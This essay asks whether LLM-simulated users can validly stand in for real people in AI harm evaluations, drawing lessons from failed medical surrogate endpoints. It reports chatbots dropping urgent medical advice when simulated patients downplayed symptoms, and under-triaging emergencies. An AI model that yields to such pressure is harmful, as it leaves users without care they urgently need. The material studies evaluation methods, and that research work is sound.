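# When can simulated users stand in for real people in AI harm evaluations?

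## What are simulated users, and what do they replace?

A simulated user is a language model that a tester has instructed to play a person in conversation with another AI system. Companies and researchers use simulated users to see how a chatbot behaves before real people depend on it, and increasingly to judge whether it would harm them. Suppose a developer worries that people who use its new health chatbot will ignore a dangerous symptom, such as crushing chest pain, and stay at home. The developer could recruit patients and wait to see what they do. Instead, it writes 1,000 character descriptions, has a language model play each one, and finds that the chatbot ends up advising rest in 80 of the conversations. The test doesn't show whether 8% of real people with chest pain would stay at home, because no one in it had chest pain or stayed at home.

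*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test much like this one, in which simulated users talked to three health chatbots on WhatsApp: a respiratory screening service in India, a hearing support programme in South Africa and a diabetes coach in Kenya. The chatbots recognised emergencies in the early turns, but backed off their urgent advice when the simulated user downplayed the symptom without adding any medical facts. One simulated patient, 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding, suggested that sex explained the blood, and the chatbot replied that light spotting which stops quickly is usually no problem. The Kenyan chatbot at first kept its urgent advice under this kind of pressure in 2 of 9 scenarios. After the team rewrote the prompts and repaired the software around the model, it did so in all 9.

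This finding about chatbots is well worth knowing before launch, but it doesn't measure how many pregnant women would have talked themselves out of going to hospital, or how many would have gone anyway because a sister insisted.

### From the model's output to harm

Harm of this sort comes at the end of a chain of events. The model's outputs and the person's messages make up a conversation, which changes what the person believes ("it's probably a pulled muscle"). That belief influences what the person does, such as calling an ambulance or waiting until morning. Waiting causes harm in some cases but not in others.

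The chain can break at any link. A reader may distrust dangerous advice and so come to no harm, or may stop reading before reaching the sound advice that would have helped. A test that stops partway along the chain is therefore informative about harm only if the tester's assumptions about the remaining links are correct. The common substitutes for the human outcome stop at different points in the chain.

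| Proxy | What the tester observes | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Whether the model gives the right answer to an exam-style question | Output, with no person in view |
| Graded reply | One reply to one written case | Output |
| Replayed conversation | A new reply inserted into a real past conversation | Output, in a real context |
| Simulated user | A whole exchange with a model playing a person | Conversation |
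| Short human experiment | What participants believe, choose or do during a session | Belief and some actions |

Grading replies alone can reveal serious errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 replies. In 52% of the emergencies, the product's advice was less urgent than it should have been. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

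Replay tests a new model on messages that real people wrote to an older one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The test ends before the user can respond to the new model. They call this a "single-turn approximation", though in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns.

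The short human experiment is the only method in the table that isn't automated. Researchers recruit people, give each a symptom to imagine, let them use the chatbot and ask what they would do next. This reaches a later step in the chain than the other methods, but it doesn't reach harm itself because the participants know they aren't ill.

A developer who grades only single replies can miss large differences between models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results from several kinds of tests of its late 2025 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. On single messages with clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6%. Over multi-turn conversations, the rates were 56% and 86%. When the models had to continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, the rates were 36% and 91%.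 The tests differ in difficulty as well as length, so the larger gaps can't be attributed to length alone.

### The case for testing interactions

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the general case for evaluating interactions over time. Their example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a safety check, but the student's decisions and attachments gradually shift. Grading replies one at a time can't detect this harm because it builds up over many replies.

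They had two other complaints about the tests of the time. One was that standard tests were designed for a universal user, although people differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models respond differently to different people. The more basic complaint was that testing what a model produces doesn't measure its effect on anyone. A grader can label a reply manipulative without learning whether it changed a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to measure people's beliefs and feelings, their actions during and after the exchange, and the quality of what the person and the model produce together. They distinguish deliberate misuse from unintended harm, which can affect the user or somebody else. The chest-pain case is unintended harm to the user, and so is their own example of a person who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off getting professional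 help.

Simulated users can satisfy this argument if the simulation captures how the user and the chatbot adapt to each other, and if someone checks its results against effects on real users. Two years on, simulations routinely include the back-and-forth, but those checks are much harder to find. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed the behaviour that experts wanted in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Despite the benchmark's name, both figures measure how the chatbots behaved, not how the conversations affected anyone's wellbeing.

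### Building a simulated user

Most simulated users have the same parts. For the chest-pain test, the *persona* might be a 58-year-old bus driver who is paid by the day and types short, misspelled messages. His *goal* is to hear that he can finish his shift. The *hidden facts*, which he mentions only if the chatbot asks, are that the pain spreads to his left arm and that his father died of a heart attack. A *stopping rule* ends the conversation when he reaches his goal or after ten turns. Then a *grader*, usually another language model, reads the transcript and decides whether the advice was safe.

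The instructions are written in ordinary prose. The prompt in *PersonaEval* (2026), a framework for testing interactive applications, tells the model to choose a realistic goal, reveal its needs gradually, push back where appropriate, and keep messages to one to three sentences. Much of the remaining work is controlling what information the chatbot and the simulated user each receive. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), used with 20 models, hides the persona card from the chatbot and hides the correct answers and marking scheme from the simulated user. It also grades the simulated user on whether it kept to its persona and its facts.

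Some designs script more of the simulated user's behavior. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave each simulated user a second, hidden goal, to make the chatbot fail, and planned moves for particular turns, such as stressing a deadline on turn three. The planned moves made the test more repeatable. With them, repeated runs differed 6.1% of the time in which objectives they covered, compared with 18.9% without them.

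Simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default, so Mittal and colleagues had to write scenarios in which the users downplay their symptoms. Scripting like this is a good way to find a weakness, but developers can't rely on it to estimate how often that weakness matters. If the developer makes half of the 1,000 patients stubborn, the count of 80 failures depends partly on that choice.

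Builders can make simulated users more lifelike in several ways. Mittal and colleagues had local staff compare the personas with samples of earlier conversations. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization (2025)* describes training a second model to tell simulated sessions from real ones, then using its output to improve the simulated user. These methods make the messages more realistic, but a message can sound just like one from a worried bus driver and still reflect a decision that few bus drivers would make.

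A *simulated respondent* is simpler than a simulated user. It is a language model that answers a survey or takes part in an experiment as a person would, and it need not converse with the system under test. One study can use both. In *PersonaEval*, the model that plays the user then fills in a questionnaire in character. If researchers ask the simulated bus driver whether he now plans to go to hospital, they record a language model's prediction of a belief, although the test may seem to have moved from measuring conversation to measuring belief itself.

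### Why testers use them anyway

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is speed. *Screen Before You Serve (2026)*, a paper on customer-service agents, reports running batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. Mittal and colleagues finished each round of testing in a few hours and estimate that manual testing would have taken weeks, if not months. Developers also don't have to recruit or pay participants, and they can rerun every test after each change to the chatbot.

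Rare harms are a stronger reason to use simulated users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates that replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulated user can start in the rare situation. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal, psychotic or manic states, as Axios reported in *Study* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make those users more realistic. This kind of test shows what a chatbot does once a crisis is under way, but not how often crises happen.

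Testing with real people can also be unethical. No responsible review board would let the developer assign people with real chest pain to a chatbot that might tell them to rest. Ibrahim and colleagues see simulation as promising for this reason in areas such as young people's use of AI and emotional attachment to it.

These are good reasons, but Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, observe that the assumptions behind replacing people with language models are hardest to justify where the benefit would be greatest. If a harm is too rare or too dangerous to study in people, there will be little human data to check the simulation against.

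### Matching an average and matching an effect

The developer's question was whether the chatbot *leads* people to ignore the symptom, and that calls for a comparison. Suppose 1,000 real people take part in an experiment. A coin toss gives 500 of them the chatbot and leaves the other 500 with an ordinary web search. In the chatbot group, or arm, 150 people (30%) decide to stay at home. In the search arm 100 do (20%). The *treatment effect* is the difference, 10 percentage points, or 50 extra people out of 500. In the notation that Persson and colleagues use, it is

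τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the chatbot, Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, and E is the average over everyone. No one can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the experiment compares two randomly chosen groups instead.

Now let three invented simulations attempt the same experiment.

| | Chatbot | Web search | Average of both arms | Treatment effect |
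|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 20% | 25% | +10 points |
| Simulation A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Simulation B | 15% | 5% | 10% | +10 points |
| Simulation C | 20% | 30% | 25% | −10 points |

Simulations A and C both get the average exactly right, but A would make a harmful chatbot look safe, and C would make it look like a safety measure. Simulation B is badly wrong about how many people stay at home, but it is the only one that gets the chatbot's effect right. A language model could learn roughly how cautious people are about chest pain from its training text, which would be enough for a decent average. To get the effect right, it must respond to the difference between chatbot and search as people do. The developer's original test had only one arm, so it couldn't have measured a treatment effect even with flawless simulated patients.

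Persson and colleagues applied their method to an archive of A/B tests (experiments that randomly show people one of two versions) from the website Upworthy. The uncorrected model answers recovered 39% of the human effect. At that rate, the 10 points above would shrink to about 4. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments (2026)*, which had models rate the accuracy of political headlines, found that they could recover whether an effect existed and its direction, but not necessarily its size. However, *This human study did not involve human subjects (2026)* reports that models have produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. All of this evidence comes from simulated respondents, whose task is easier than holding a conversation.

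### The same problem in medicine

In medicine, a quick measurement that replaces the outcome people care about is called a *surrogate endpoint*. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, but the strokes it should prevent may be years away, so a trial measures blood pressure. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Some drugs have improved the surrogate and harmed the patients, and statisticians have developed formal criteria for when a surrogate can be trusted. The glossary classifies surrogates by the evidence behind them as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. A validated surrogate needs strong clinical evidence that an *effect* on it predicts a specific benefit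 to patients, and even then regulators may rely on it only in a defined context. In the chest-pain case, the surrogate is the chatbot's score with simulated patients, and the outcome it replaces is a real person's untreated heart attack at home. By the glossary's standard, the scores from SIM-UT and ImpactBench are candidates, because the human checks behind them are mainly expert reviews of personas, scenarios and transcripts.

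## What went wrong when medicine relied on surrogate endpoints?

Medicine's caution about surrogate endpoints comes largely from drugs that improved a measurement while the patients gained nothing, or died sooner.

### Steadier heartbeats, more deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, although nobody had shown that the drugs kept patients alive. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) reports that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took drugs of this class for a purpose regulators hadn't approved.

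The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Patients qualified if they had at least six premature beats an hour after a heart attack, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave them one of three drugs openly and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the beats subsided. The beats subsided in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients, whose surrogate had already responded to treatment, were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo in the main trial.

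The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is one extra death for roughly every 22 people treated. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

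The trial's safety board discovered this in April 1989 "to its surprise", according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The trial's designers hadn't expected it either. According to DeMets's lecture *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, they had set a formal threshold for stopping early if the drugs helped, but only an advisory one for harm. Milder complications would have given no warning, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal second heart attacks were about as common on placebo as on the drugs in the final count.

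*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with the remaining drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia. They stopped that phase early too.

### Better cholesterol, more deaths

Torcetrapib improved two surrogates for heart attack risk. It raised HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, and lowered LDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. People with high HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks, and people with high LDL tend to have more.

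The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a random half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9% in the torcetrapib group. But patients on torcetrapib died at a rate 58% higher than the others (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Major cardiovascular events, which the drug was meant to prevent, occurred at a rate 25% higher. Researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days (NEJM Clinician).

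Torcetrapib had raised blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, but this didn't clearly explain the extra deaths. Patients whose blood pressure rose most had a *lower* death rate than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The extra deaths came from both cardiovascular and other causes. Barter and colleagues also measured a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. They concluded that the mechanism was unknown and couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Researchers were still studying the question in December 2025, when *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* identified 17 blood proteins through which the drug may have caused harm.

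### Slower tumour growth, no proven gain in survival

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, is a cancer drug that restricts a tumour's blood supply. Its surrogate endpoint was *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In breast cancer that has spread, doctors mostly judge growth from scans.

E2100, the first large trial of bevacizumab as an initial treatment for metastatic breast cancer, randomly assigned 722 patients to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab, according to CancerNetwork's *Avastin benefits metastatic breast cancer*. Bevacizumab halved the rate of progression. But *Paclitaxel plus bevacizumab versus paclitaxel alone for metastatic breast cancer* (2007) reports that median overall survival was similar, at 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.16).

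Outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency approved the drug anyway in February 2008, under a programme called *accelerated approval*, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on a surrogate endpoint if the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. The head of the FDA's cancer drug office later recommended reversing the decision in a memo, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010), which gives the results of those trials.

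| Trial and chemotherapy | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1, taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1, capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months |

AVADO enrolled 736 patients, as NEJM Clinician notes, so it was no smaller than the trial it was supposed to confirm. Pazdur suspected that E2100's result was a "random high", because its researchers had stopped it after 65% of the planned events. Neither these trials nor an earlier one in patients who had already had several treatments showed longer survival, and there was no good evidence that patients felt better. The side effects included bleeding, strokes and perforated organs, and 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials died of causes related to the drug.

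The FDA revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer in November 2011. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg told reporters that the drug did too little for these patients to justify its risks, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer*. The European Medicines Agency dropped its approval of Avastin with docetaxel but kept its approval with paclitaxel, because it was convinced that the paclitaxel combination delayed the cancer's progression without shortening life.

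This failure was milder than the other two, because bevacizumab did slow tumour growth and the trials didn't show that it shortened lives. E2100 alone couldn't rule out a modest gain in survival. The two regulators disagreed mainly about whether a few months without visible tumour growth are worth having for their own sake. If they are, progression-free survival is partly an outcome in itself, not only a surrogate.

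### Why surrogates fail

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published an explanation of such failures that researchers still use. They drew the disease, the surrogate, the outcome and the treatment as points joined by causal arrows. In the ideal case, the disease leads to the outcome only through the surrogate, and the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the surrogate. DeMets reprints the drawings in his lecture, along with four ways reality can differ from the ideal.

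The surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. Pneumonia causes fever and can also cause death, but the fever doesn't cause the death. Paracetamol lowers the patient's temperature but doesn't treat the infection. Among untreated patients, temperature might still predict death fairly well, since both reflect how severe the infection is.

A disease can also cause harm in several ways, while the treatment prevents only the one that involves the surrogate. A heart attack survivor can die from a disturbed rhythm, a weakened heart muscle or another blocked artery. Even a drug that safely eliminated dangerous rhythms would leave the other risks in place, so anyone judging it by its effect on rhythm would overestimate its effect on survival.

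A treatment can also work by a path that the surrogate doesn't measure, which can make a good treatment look useless. DeMets gives the example of a trial of tight blood sugar control in 1,441 patients with diabetes. Early on, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye, a possible surrogate for blindness, were trending in the wrong direction under tight control. But over an average of six years, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment, so researchers who trusted the early trend might have abandoned an effective treatment.

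Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. Suppose a cholesterol drug prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients by lowering cholesterol and causes 30 by disturbing their hormones. The net result is 10 extra deaths, but the cholesterol readings reflect only the 20 it prevented. Measuring cholesterol more precisely, or in more patients, wouldn't reveal the 30 it caused. A test with simulated users would likewise miss any harm a chatbot does to people that never appears in the conversation.

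This last pattern fits torcetrapib best, although no one has settled the mechanism. It probably matters in CAST too. If the extra heartbeats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have left the death rates in the two groups about equal. Instead, the death rate more than doubled with treatment, so the drugs must have done some harm of their own. With bevacizumab, deaths from side effects may have cancelled a small benefit from slower tumour growth, or slower growth may have brought no benefit.

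Fleming and DeMets summed up the problem in the phrase "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Cancer patients whose tumours shrink on treatment live longer than those whose tumours don't, but they may have been healthier or had slower cancers to begin with. A drug that shrinks more tumours therefore won't necessarily lengthen more lives. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming cite a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. The correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57, where 1 would be perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.42 for effects on progression-free survival. Short-term tumour measurements are a poor guide to the important effects checkpoint inhibitors can have on survival long after the first scans.

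### Surrogates that earned trust

LDL cholesterol has been a very good surrogate for one group of drugs, the statins. The evidence comes from large trials that measured both cholesterol and deaths. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, 4,444 patients with heart disease took either a statin or a placebo for about five years. The statin lowered LDL by 35%, and 182 patients on it died, compared with 256 on placebo. By 2010, researchers had pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that each reduction of one millimole per litre in LDL went with roughly a fifth fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

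Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, by a quarter, but more of the patients taking it died. This is consistent with the statin trials, which established that LDL predicts the benefit of *statins*. A drug that works differently can have different side effects. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming give the general rule that researchers validate a surrogate for a drug or a class of drugs, and the result may not carry over even to another drug in the same class. They count blood pressure as validated for drugs that treat high blood pressure, and cancer recurrence as validated for one family of chemotherapy given after colon cancer surgery. In both cases the evidence came from combining many completed trials.

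HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, so counting them seemed a natural way to tell whether a drug was working. DeMets describes a trial of two drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients. After two months, the CD4 counts in the two groups differed by 20 cells, too many to put down to chance. Yet the drugs were about equally good at preventing AIDS or death, which occurred in 157 patients on ddI and 152 on ddC.

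Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has been a better surrogate endpoint. It's closer to the cause of the disease, and HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. Those facts made it plausible, as CD4 counts had been, but regulators had grounds to rely on it because treatments that suppressed the virus more strongly also kept more people alive and well. In ACTG 320, a trial of 1,156 patients published in 1997, researchers added a drug from a new class to two older ones. Viral load fell much further, and 6% of patients developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on the older drugs alone.

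### How many surrogates have evidence like this?

The FDA publishes a table of surrogate endpoints that it accepts in drug trials. The table covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group, according to *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022). In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, Wallach and colleagues (2024) examined 37 of these surrogates, for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For each surrogate, they looked for published analyses that pooled clinical trials and compared treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on clinical outcomes.

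They found none for 22 of the 37 surrogates (59%). The other 15 had 54 such analyses, covering 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. For 59 of these pairings, researchers had reported how closely effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome were correlated across trials. Only 10 of the 59 had any analysis with a correlation of at least 0.85, the study's threshold for a strong association.

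These numbers don't show that the remaining surrogates are bad. In many cases, nobody has published a test of the surrogate, and regulators may hold trial data that outsiders haven't seen. Jordan reports in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (2024) that Wallach wants the FDA to summarise the evidence next to each surrogate or make clear when there are no studies. In cancer, only one of the FDA's own 15 analyses comparing a surrogate with overall survival found a strong correlation.

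### The cost of waiting

Waiting for final outcomes is not always safe either. If a drug works, patients it could have saved die while researchers count deaths to prove it. This problem was urgent in the early years of AIDS. According to a literature table from the National Academies, Machado and colleagues saw both ethical and practical reasons for speeding up decisions about HIV drugs in a 1990 paper, but warned that surrogates could seriously overstate the benefit of a drug whose toxic effects appeared late.

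When long trials discourage companies from developing a drug, the harm to patients who needed it goes unseen. A patent lasts for a fixed term, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. Trials in late-stage cancer are short because the patients don't live long, while trials of prevention or early treatment can take many years. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, present evidence that this difference steers private cancer research away from long-term projects, and they judge that the value of the life-years at stake "appears large". One remedy they examine is wider use of surrogates. According to SciTechDaily, Williams has said that this applies only to surrogates that mainstream medicine already accepts. The remedy is therefore available only after someone has run the long trials.

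Critics reply that surrogates save less time than people suppose. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), a paper on prostate cancer, cites an analysis that found the time saved was fairly limited. It also cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogates, which found that only 14% later showed an improvement in overall survival. Some of the other drugs may also extend survival but not have been tested in a trial large enough to detect it. Still, the figure suggests that for years after a quick approval, we often don't know whether a drug extends survival.

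Accelerated approval is meant to get drugs to patients sooner while still finding out whether they help. The FDA created it in 1992 and has since used it for more than 300 drugs, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (2026). It worked as designed with bevacizumab, although almost four years passed between approval and withdrawal. But it depends on follow-up trials, which the FDA now often doesn't require for cancer drugs. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 US approvals. The share based on trials with overall survival as the main outcome fell from 40% between 2006 and 2010 to 18.7% between 2021 and 2025, when tumour shrinkage was the most common basis. Most of the recent approvals that relied on surrogates were regular ones, which don't oblige the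 company to confirm that patients benefit.

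## How does medicine decide whether a surrogate can be trusted?

Between 20% and 78% of randomised trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*). Medicine needs surrogates, so statisticians have looked for ways to tell in advance which ones will mislead. They developed most of their methods to fix an earlier one that required more data than real trials had.

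### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard in 1989. He called a measurement a surrogate for an outcome if testing whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid way to test whether it affects the outcome. Under this standard, a drug must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or neither.

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out four conditions for checking in a trial whether a surrogate can be trusted. Z is the treatment a patient received, S is the surrogate and T is the true outcome. The distribution of true outcomes among patients who received treatment Z is written f(T | Z).

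- The treatment changes the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment changes the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- For someone who already knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last condition, the *surrogacy condition*, is the hardest to meet. Torcetrapib did not meet it, because patients on the drug died more often than expected from their improved cholesterol readings.

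Buyse and Molenberghs applied the conditions to a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart at six months, and the outcome was losing at least three lines at one year.

| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines at six months | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
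| Lost three lines at one year | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among patients who had lost two at six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among the other patients | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Interferon worsened patients' sight at both dates, so the first two conditions hold. The third also holds, because patients who had lost two lines at six months were far more likely to have lost three by the end of the year. The surrogacy condition requires the placebo and interferon figures to match within each of the last two rows. They don't quite match, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.34).

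Failing to find a difference isn't evidence that the condition holds, because a trial of 190 patients can miss a sizeable one. The smaller the trial, the more easily a bad surrogate passes, so the test can only rule surrogates out.

Buyse and Molenberghs showed that the four conditions match Prentice's definition when the surrogate has only two values, but not always when it has more. In their artificial example, each arm has 500 patients, whose surrogate readings are good, middling or bad. The risk of the outcome is 20%, 50% and 80% in these groups, whichever treatment patients receive. The treatment changes the surrogate a great deal by moving 200 patients out of the middle group, 100 to good and 100 to bad, but 280 patients in each arm still have the outcome.

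### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced the pass-or-fail test with an estimate. Their *proportion explained* is the share of the treatment's effect on the outcome that disappears after adjusting for the surrogate:

PE = 1 − β_S / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. In the eye trial, β was 0.66 and β_S was 0.36 (both log odds ratios), so the surrogate explained 45% of interferon's effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −30% to 435%.

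This measure isn't a true proportion, because it can be negative or exceed 100%, for example if adjusting for the surrogate reverses the direction of the treatment effect. Freedman and colleagues wanted the lower end of its confidence interval to exceed a figure such as 50% or 75%, which is possible only if the trial finds an overwhelmingly significant effect on the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that even if the eye trial had included 1,900 patients with the same pattern of results, the interval would have run from 22% to 75%. The method therefore requires researchers to know a drug's effect on the outcome so precisely that they would hardly need a surrogate.

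Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two measures in its place. The *relative effect* is β / α, the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial it was 0.94, so interferon's effects on the two were almost the same size. The *adjusted association* measures how strongly the surrogate and outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment. It was strong in the eye trial, with an odds ratio of 18.5.

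Separating the two was an advance, since one is about groups and the other about individuals. But the confidence interval for the relative effect was wide, from 0.20 to 3.15. Enrolling more patients would narrow it but wouldn't show whether the next drug will have the same ratio. Researchers need more than one trial to learn that.

### Predicting patients and predicting effects

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, therefore combined many trials. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, give the model in full. In simpler notation, for patient j in trial i, it is

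S_ij = a_i + ΔS_i Z_ij + e_ij

T_ij = b_i + ΔT_i Z_ij + u_ij

Z_ij is 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the old one. The terms a_i and b_i are the trial's averages on the old treatment, while ΔS_i and ΔT_i are the new treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome in that trial. The remaining terms, e_ij and u_ij, are the patient's own departures from the average. The model yields two measures:

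R²_indiv = (correlation between e and u)²

R²_trial = 1 − Var(ΔT | surrogate results) / Var(ΔT)

R²_indiv measures the *individual-level association*. It is high if patients who do better than average on the surrogate also do better than average on the outcome. R²_trial measures the *trial-level association*, which is the share of the between-trial variation in ΔT that the surrogate results predict. It ranges from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction).

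A surrogate can do well on the first measure and fail completely on the second. Take five invented trials, each comparing a different new cancer drug with the same old one. The surrogate is a clear scan after six months, and the outcome is being alive after five years. On the old drug, 40% of patients get a clear scan. Of those, 80% are alive after five years, compared with 40% of the others, so 56% survive overall. These are the results on the new drugs:

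| Trial | Clear scans | Alive, with clear scan | Alive, without | Alive overall | Effect on scans | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | +10 points | +4 points |
| 2 | 55% | 82% | 42% | 64% | +15 points | +8 points |
| 3 | 60% | 66% | 26% | 50% | +20 points | −6 points |
| 4 | 65% | 74% | 34% | 60% | +25 points | +4 points |
| 5 | 70% | 74% | 34% | 62% | +30 points | +6 points |

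In every arm of every trial, patients with a clear scan are 40 percentage points more likely to be alive, so a doctor could rightly use the scan to tell a patient what to expect. But the correlation between the last two columns is exactly zero. The drug in trial 2 produced half as many extra clear scans as the drug in trial 5, yet it saved more lives. A simulated user could fail in the same way. It might accurately show which kinds of people ignore chest pain, but not which of two chatbots leads more people to ignore it.

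Something similar has happened in breast cancer. Some patients take drugs before surgery. If a pathologist then finds no cancer left in the removed tissue, doctors call this a *pathological complete response*. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response went on to have relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet how much a drug raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it delayed relapse (R²_trial = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

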